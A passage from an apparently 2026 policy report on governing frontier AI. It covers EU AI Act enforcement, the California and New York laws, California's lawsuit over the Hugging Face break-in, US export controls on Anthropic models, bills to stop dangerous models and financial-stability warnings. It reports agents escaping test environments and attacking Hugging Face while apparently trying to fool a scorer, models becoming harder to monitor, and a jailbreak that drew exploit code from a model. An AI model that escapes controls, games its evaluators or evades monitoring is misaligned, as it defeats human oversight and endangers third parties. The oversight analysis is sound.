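The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In early 2026, GPAI Safeguards, a website that tracks the Code, listed xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, citing legal uncertainties and demands that went beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek had not taken part.

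A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with the Code's one by one. They also warn that these companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

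This gives companies a reason to sign, but it also makes more work for the AI Office. Signatories' reports use the same headings, so officials can compare them side by side, whereas Meta, which hasn't signed, can organise its evidence as it likes.

### Who answers for risk inside a company

Officials also need to know whom to ask at each company. The Code requires a company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk and describe them in its framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets these duties and includes a checklist.

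- Risk oversight means supervising how the company handles systemic risk as a whole.
- Risk ownership means managing the risks themselves, for instance as head of the team that trains a model.
- Risk support and monitoring means helping the owners and keeping watch over their work.
- Risk assurance means checking independently that the whole arrangement works.

Banks divide responsibility similarly, so that the people who profit from a risk are not the only ones who judge it. The Code also requires the company to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. An assurance team is less independent if it has to ask the product team for chips before it can test a model.

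The Hugging Face incident shows why a clear risk owner matters. A named owner might not have overruled the June advice to let the suspicious network activity continue, but investigators would have known whose decision it was. Officials can't tell from an organisation chart whether the person named has enough authority to halt a valuable training run, so they would also have to look at past decisions.

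### What the AI Office can demand

Before 2 August 2026 the AI Office depended on companies' cooperation. It now has legal powers over providers of general-purpose models, including:

- Article 91: it can require documents and information, and must state the purpose of the request and a deadline.
- Article 92: it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access through a software interface or to the source code.
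- Article 101: it can fine a company that breaks the rules, refuses access or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

Article 93 adds the power to require corrective measures, and in serious cases to take a model off the market.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond.

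The European Commission says its first tool of choice is the technical compliance dialogue, in which officials and company engineers discuss how to assess and reduce risks. These dialogues are faster than a legal dispute, and staff on both sides can admit that a method is immature. But outsiders cannot see whether the company changed anything as a result.

### The first four months of enforcement

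The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the questions that the Office expected companies to have already worked out whether their models count as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

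The Office also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints from the public, and reports from companies that build on someone else's model. These channels are among the few sources of information that the developer does not control.

OpenAI and Anthropic soon received more specific questions, about the summer's break-ins. These requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed them in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

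In November the Commission asked for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December that officials were still assessing the answers, according to a Commission spokesperson. The article also cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

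An investigation would have to settle whether the Act applies to the break-ins. The Act exempts research, as well as testing and development before a model reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. Bloomberg's sources think they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

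The exemption looks easier to claim for OpenAI's research model, which ran most of the agents, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship at the time. Signatories of the Code agreed to assess risks during development, but breaking a voluntary commitment does not automatically breach the Act. If the exemption covers everything before release, the AI Office will have little power over the stage when companies run their models with the fewest safeguards.

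It is also unclear how much the Office knew at the time. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But a Commission official said both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. Even in that account, the Office relied on the companies to report the incidents.

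A small team has to read all these answers. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told Parliament in June that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July, or about one specialist for each company that received the August questions. A team that size may be able to check written answers, but testing models is much slower, as AISI's work on the Zero Energy range shows.

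### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases a new one, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers above the law's $500 million revenue line have further duties:

- They must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons.
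- Their reports on new models must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but requires companies to report incidents sooner and sets higher penalties for repeat offenders. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

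| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the safety framework | AI Office in full; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
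| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Academics and journalists can read the frameworks that companies publish under California law and point out what is missing, whereas in the EU mostly officials see the details. The EU's approach lets companies disclose more, because they don't have to worry about competitors or attackers reading what they submit. But if the AI Office misses a problem, there may be no one else who can spot it.

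California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies it applies to. It equals 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Publicity and the threat of other lawsuits probably matter more to such companies.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and the agents seem to have been trying to fool a scorer rather than their developer. OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 didn't require it to report the attack. The attack fits the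 EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches much better.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The company had promised secure test environments and robust monitoring, but according to the complaint it broke its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

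Bonta bases the suit on two general laws that are much older than frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law covers things that harm a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone who relies on connected computers.

He wants the court to order changes to those practices and make the company give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks $2,500 for each violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That is far below the maximum under SB 53, but if a court counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, the total would be $250 million.

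OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also promises to keep working with the attorney general's office.

The two sides disagree most directly about how much information OpenAI provided. The complaint says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But it also says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI may have been unusually open about one incident while withholding details of many others. The court has not ruled on any of these allegations.

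If Bonta wins, companies will have a stronger reason to keep the safety promises they publish, but also a reason to promise less. It is easier to show that a company broke its word if it said it "will" monitor every agent than if it said it "may". SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which limits how much they can leave unsaid, but it gives them considerable freedom over the wording.

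### What companies leave out

Investors can compare two companies' accounts because both follow common accounting rules and outside auditors check them. Frontier AI companies have no common reporting rules, and outside checks are patchy. Martino Lena argues that the Code identifies the steps at which a company must disclose something but largely lets it decide what is relevant and how to describe it. A company can therefore meet its obligations while revealing little.

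Many of the missing details are judgements that look like technical results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because it considered the model's alignment the main safeguard. Better tests would help measure how much harder monitoring had become, but whether that justified delaying the release would still be a matter of judgement.

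Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's development where companies must make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Companies would record what they decided at each point and why. The Office would not prescribe these decisions, but it could see, for example, that one company treats refusals as proof of ability while another treats them as proof of safety, and ask the outlier to explain. A first version could draw on documents companies have already published.

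The proposal would cost little and make companies easier to compare. But it would depend on honest and specific answers, and companies could learn to fill every field with safe phrases from their lawyers. Officials would still need to check the underlying facts to find false results. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' figures for computing power and test results.

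Some of these checks are feasible now. The AI Office can compare a company's two estimates of training compute and use Article 92 to repeat a few tests itself. It could choose the tests at random, so a company would not know which results officials would check.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who see daily operations as well as paperwork. An inspector at OpenAI in June might have learned about the agents' message board when staff did, weeks before the attack. Permanent inspectors could also see training runs and internal agents, which matter most if companies increasingly use their best models in-house.

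Staffing would be difficult, because two inspectors at each of ten companies would take 20 people, more than half of the evaluation unit Stan counted in July. Inspectors who work beside the same engineers for years may also come to share their assumptions, so the EU would need to rotate them. Most leading laboratories are in the United States, and Article 92 gives the Commission access to models but no explicit power to station staff on a company's premises. The EU would probably need the companies' agreement or a new law. Anthropic has accepted the idea in principle by committing to host outside evaluators.

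### The companies' objections

During the drafting of the Code, industry respondents opposed compulsory outside assessment because qualified evaluators are scarce, the science is young, and there are no agreed criteria for judging whether an outside test is valid. A company that has to arrange such a test may also take its own specialists away from more useful safety work. The shortage of evaluators is real, but it is also a reason for companies to help train them and give them enough time. METR's review of Anthropic's survey also shows that outsiders can, just by reading a company's documents, find mistakes the company missed.

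Secrecy is a stronger objection. Criminals could use a full account of a model's hacking skills or a laboratory's defences, and training methods are very valuable to competitors. Industry submissions opposed giving evaluators unrestricted access, partly for these reasons. But they are better reasons to keep such details from the public than from a regulator. California lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security if they explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The AI Office has to protect the information it holds, since a collection of every developer's weaknesses would be an attractive target.

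Companies also complain about overlapping duties. From January 2027, a company could have to decide separately whether to report one break-in by an escaped agent to Brussels, Sacramento and New York, under three definitions and with deadlines of five days, 15 days and 72 hours. Its engineers may have to do this while still trying to stop the attack. The duplication seems manageable for safety frameworks, since OpenAI already covers the EU and California in one document. For incident reports, the three authorities could agree on a common form and let each company file it once, by the shortest deadline that applies.

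## How governments review, restrict and stop a model

A government that doubts a company's paperwork can run its own tests on a model before release, limit who may use it afterwards, or stop it. In June 2026 the United States set up a review scheme and, ten days later, restricted two models that were already on sale. Congress is now considering when the government should be able to stop a model altogether.

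### Early access for the US government

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers the models most capable of hacking. In the text that the Federal Register carries, a developer that takes part goes through these steps:

1. It asks whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. The National Security Agency decides, using its classified cyber tests.
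2. If the answer is yes, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property protect the model during that time.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days cover only the government's own testing. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have exclusive access to the model, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

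A month is long enough to run existing tests such as the Zero Energy range, but AISI took months to build that range. If a model shows an ability that no existing test covers, a month is probably too short to develop a new test.

The order does not let the government hold a model back after the 30 days are over. A developer can decline to take part, or release its model despite an alarming result. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but this clause limits only how officials may read that section. Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the order does not stop an agency from requiring a licence under one of those laws.

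The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers refuse to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Federal systems would also be a target for attackers because they would hold sensitive details about many companies' models. The order provides no new money, but it builds on existing practice. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release.

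Another criticism is that the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models as third parties. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners. A company with early access can repair its systems before its competitors, so without public criteria the government will find it hard to show that it isn't favouring some companies.

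The government finished the scheme in early August. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August and announced a meeting with industry for the next day, but did not describe the scheme's contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

Anthropic's promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) suggest what the government may be getting: early access to the company's safeguards as well as its models, technical staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. The promises cover any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, which is broader than the order's focus on cyber skill.

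### Voluntary tests in Britain, compulsory filing in China

AISI also depends on companies' consent. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Besides hacking, AISI examines biological and chemical misuse, loss of control and the strength of safeguards. It publishes many of its results, so researchers outside government can criticise its methods, which they cannot do with a classified American test.

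The weakness of relying on consent is that a company can refuse, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1. AISI also can't stop a release after a bad result, although a company that ignored a public warning would have trouble justifying the release if something went wrong.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers public chatbots, and companies complete the process before launch. The company does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, and the Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices review the result. By the end of 2024 the agency had registered 302 services.

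A Chinese technical standard from 2024 contains the kind of numerical pass mark that American and European rules lack:

- At least 90% of the answers to 1,000 or more randomly chosen test questions must be acceptable.
- The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer.

The limit on unnecessary refusals is useful, because a regulator that punishes only harmful answers encourages companies to make their models refuse too much. But the pass mark would be far too low for a catastrophic risk, since a service that gives 80 unacceptable answers in 1,000 still passes. The standard lists 31 risks, mostly about content such as incitement against the state, discrimination and violations of privacy, and was not designed to measure whether a model can break into a power company. The rules also exempt models that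 a company does not offer to the public in China, so they are not a general control on publishing model weights for use abroad.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. By then, about 200 firms had access to Mythos models through the programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

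On Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said that evening that the letter had arrived at 5:21 pm without specific details of the security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The order was aimed at foreigners and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

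The concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

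Officials may have had other reasons. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. At least one security researcher who saw the Amazon work disputed that it was a jailbreak. Since neither the letter nor the government's evidence was public, outsiders had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

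On 26 June, a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted. It had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, but the general public could use it, and the government apparently trusted a short list of users more than the safeguards.

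OpenAI announced the same day that, after a request from the administration, it would give its new GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. The restriction on one company had thus changed how a competitor released its model, although the government had not ordered the competitor to do so.

Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it said that the models no longer need a licence for export or for use by foreigners in the United States. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but only some American organisations got Mythos 5 back at first. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners at home and abroad.

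By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the shutdown fixed a small weakness in a system that was already good. The government also obtained Anthropic's promises of earlier access and closer cooperation, which may matter more in the long run.

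Commentators with different views of regulation disliked how the government had acted. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes two free-market policy analysts who warned that unexplained controls would make companies slow the release of new models. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later fits that prediction, although the government itself wanted a slower release.

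### An export law applied to an online service

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

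Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce demand a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm sees several problems with applying these rules to Anthropic's models:

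- Export law covers goods, software and technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights, but the government had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology.
- Anthropic's customers do not receive the model. They send it questions over the internet. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce took the view that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the department lacks it.
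- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, yet the letter required a licence for every foreigner, including a Canadian or a Briton.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The restrictions lasted only 18 days, so the courts had little time to decide anything. A company that receives such a letter has to obey or risk penalties long before a judge can rule on whether the letter is lawful.

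The letter also did not specify what makes a model dangerous enough to restrict. Hoefer distinguishes two theories. Under the first, a government acts only if a model adds materially to what an adversary can already do. This is the idea of marginal risk, and Anthropic relied on it when it argued that weaker models could find the same flaws. Under the second, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restricting a model, even if other models have the same ability.

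A government that waits for proof of added risk may act too late, because it cannot take back an ability once it has spread. But if it acts on the ability alone, it could restrict nearly every frontier model. Hoefer also points out that judging added risk takes detailed knowledge of what other models around the world can do, so officials may come to act on the ability alone simply because that test is easier to apply.

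A shared scale for jailbreaks could narrow the disagreement. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Officials could then distinguish a jailbreak that unlocks one borderline task from one that disables a whole class of safeguards. Anthropic believes no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. If so, a rule that treats any jailbreak as grounds for restriction would block every model.

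But companies are building the added-risk theory into the scale, since a jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if weaker models can already do what it unlocks. A government that prefers to act on ability alone would need to weight the criteria differently or use its own scale.

### Who must prove what before a model is stopped

Congress could replace improvised letters with a procedure made for AI. The main bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July with four colleagues from both parties. The bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee when LegiScan recorded its status (*FRONTIER Act*). Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published in October. The EU already has such a power under Article 93 of the AI Act.

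Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to require a provider to comply with the Act, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. To require safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model under Article 92 and find "serious and substantiated concern" of such a risk at EU level. For withdrawal, Article 93 requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

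The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, but the Commission can shorten or skip this period in an emergency. The Act sets no deadline for the whole process. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses to comply.

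The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill largely copies California's definition of catastrophic risk but adds help with cyber weapons, so it would cover some attacks directed by human hackers.

"Imminent" has a weaker meaning in the bill than in everyday speech. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk. A material chance of disaster that exists now could therefore be enough, and the Secretary would not need to show that the disaster is about to happen.

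An order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer gets a chance to object and fix the problem beforehand unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
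3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at the latest. Before it does, the Secretary can issue a final order, with a written finding and reasons, that lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

A developer that asks for a hearing on the tenth day may wait until day 40 for a decision. Courts cannot review the order until it becomes final, except on constitutional claims, so a company could lose up to 45 days of business before a judge hears its case. A federal court in Washington can then overturn the order only on limited grounds, for example if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during review unless the court suspends it. Each day of violation could cost the company $10 million, and deliberate violations could lead to prison.

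Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An independent evaluator who finds such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

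Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. The draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

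| | Article 93 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington |
| What officials must show | A serious and substantiated concern, for new safeguards; necessity, for withdrawal | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk from one of three sources |
| How fast a stop can begin | No fixed time; usually after an evaluation | On delivery of a provisional order | When the judge rules |
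| What they can stop | Supply in the EU | Development, release and internal use | Release or use |

### Which mistakes each standard invites

No standard can prevent both stopping a safe model and failing to stop a dangerous one when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose officials receive warnings about 100 models. Sixty of the warnings have a 2% chance of being right, 30 have a 20% chance and ten have a 70% chance. On average, about 14 of the 100 models would be dangerous.

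| Officials stop a model if the chance of danger is at least | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 10% | 13 | 1 | 27 |
| 1% | 14 | 0 | 86 |

None of the three texts gives a percentage, but they imply different standards. A preliminary determination under the FRONTIER Act could rest on fairly weak evidence, so the Secretary would probably catch more of the dangerous models but also stop more of the safe ones. The bill limits the harm from stopping safe models by keeping early orders short. Stopping 27 safe models for 45 days each does much less harm than banning them permanently, and the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

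The draft protects developers least against bad faith. The Secretary both issues the order and decides the developer's appeal, either directly or through a hearing officer. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could keep its newest model off the market for six weeks. Anthropic has reason to worry about this because the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after a dispute over military use of its models. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government.

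Anthropic's own proposal guards against such abuse by giving the decision to a judge, but it is much more likely to miss a dangerous model. Commerce would need to build a detailed case and convince a judge who has no technical staff, while the model stays in use. Evaluators might also fail to raise the first warning, because they could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. One legal researcher whom Hashim cites expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would license evaluators and let Commerce revoke a licence.

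Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this defence, arguing that a draft circulated by a company becomes the starting point for negotiation. Critics had also objected that the draft's wording on overriding state laws would stop state courts as well as legislatures from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Cimino conceded that this wording was not precise enough and promised to revise it.

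Under Article 93, the Commission is more likely to act too late than to withdraw a harmless model by mistake. An evaluation, a dialogue and a period for comment make a mistaken withdrawal unlikely, but the AI Office's evaluation unit is small. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days when the United States acted, and the Commission could hardly have begun an evaluation in that time. It can, however, act against slower harms, such as large-scale manipulation of voters, which neither American text covers.

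The June case would have been hard to justify under any of these standards on the public facts. A model that finds flaws a much weaker model can also find does not appear to pose a present risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. However, one detail of the FRONTIER Act would have counted against Anthropic. The bill excludes dangerous information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, so showing that rival AI models give the same answers would not meet that exception.

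The bill might not prevent another letter like the one in June either. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter relied on the danger of foreign military intelligence. A later Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the new law does not apply. A court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

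All three procedures work best on a model that its developer still controls. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them, and would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's output. It would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights. Officials would therefore have to act on an open-weight model before its weights are published, but at that stage American and British testers see a model only if its developer agrees.

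## How financial authorities judge the risk

Central banks and financial supervisors cannot make an AI company withdraw a model, but they can tell banks to prepare for it. They therefore assess what could happen to the financial system if attackers or investors used the model. The risk depends on the model's abilities, how many banks run the same software, and how quickly they can repair it.

### A formal warning

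The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) issues a warning when it identifies a significant systemic risk to financial stability. A warning describes a danger without ordering anyone to act. The ESRB can also issue a recommendation, which is stronger because the authorities it addresses must justify any failure to act. The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) asks all ESRB members, including national central banks and supervisors, to take frontier models into account in their work.

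The ESRB's General Board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). Between the two meetings, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's small test network. The ESRB's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026) describes the new abilities as a "structural increase" in cyber risk, meaning a lasting one. The board thought other economic and financial risks had eased over the same period, partly because of an announced agreement to end the war in the Middle East, so the higher cyber rating did not simply reflect general pessimism.

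The rating is based mainly on tests and reports of what the models can do. The ESRB acknowledges in its accompanying note that there is little data on how people use them in practice.

### From a software flaw to a loss of confidence

The warning and the note describe a chain of events that could turn better hacking tools into a financial crisis:

1. Models find many more flaws. Discoveries of serious flaws in widely used software used to be rare, so banks could deal with them one at a time.
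2. Banks have less time to fix them, because models turn flaws into working attacks so quickly.
3. Banks must choose between two dangers. If they test every patch before installing it, known flaws stay open for longer. If they skip tests, a faulty patch may bring down their systems.
4. One flaw exposes many banks, because they use similar software and rely on the same few cloud, security and AI providers.
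5. Customers and investors lose confidence. Even short outages can persuade people to move their money if they happen repeatedly or at several banks at once.

The choice in the third step can be hard. In an invented example, a bank can test and install 20 critical patches a week, but 60 arrive each week. After four weeks, 160 known flaws remain unpatched. If the bank instead installs all 60 each week without testing, and one in 200 causes an outage, it can expect an outage about every three weeks. Faulty updates can be very expensive even without an attacker. The note cites estimates that the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, in which a security company's update crashed computers around the world, cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

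Banks usually fix the most dangerous flaws first and leave minor ones for later. But a frontier model can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which makes this method less safe.

Shared software matters because the financial system has relied on successful attacks being rare and seldom overlapping. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of an outage in a given week. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that ten or more banks have an outage in the same week is about one in 13 million. If a single shared program causes every outage, all 100 banks have a 1% chance of going down together each week. Both cases average one outage a week, so a supervisor who examined each bank separately would see no difference.

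Authorities have only a partial view of these shared exposures. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but some firms are exempt. The registers may also omit a supplier's own suppliers or an open-source component embedded in a product.

### Who gains and who loses

The ESRB identifies three asymmetries that frontier models change:

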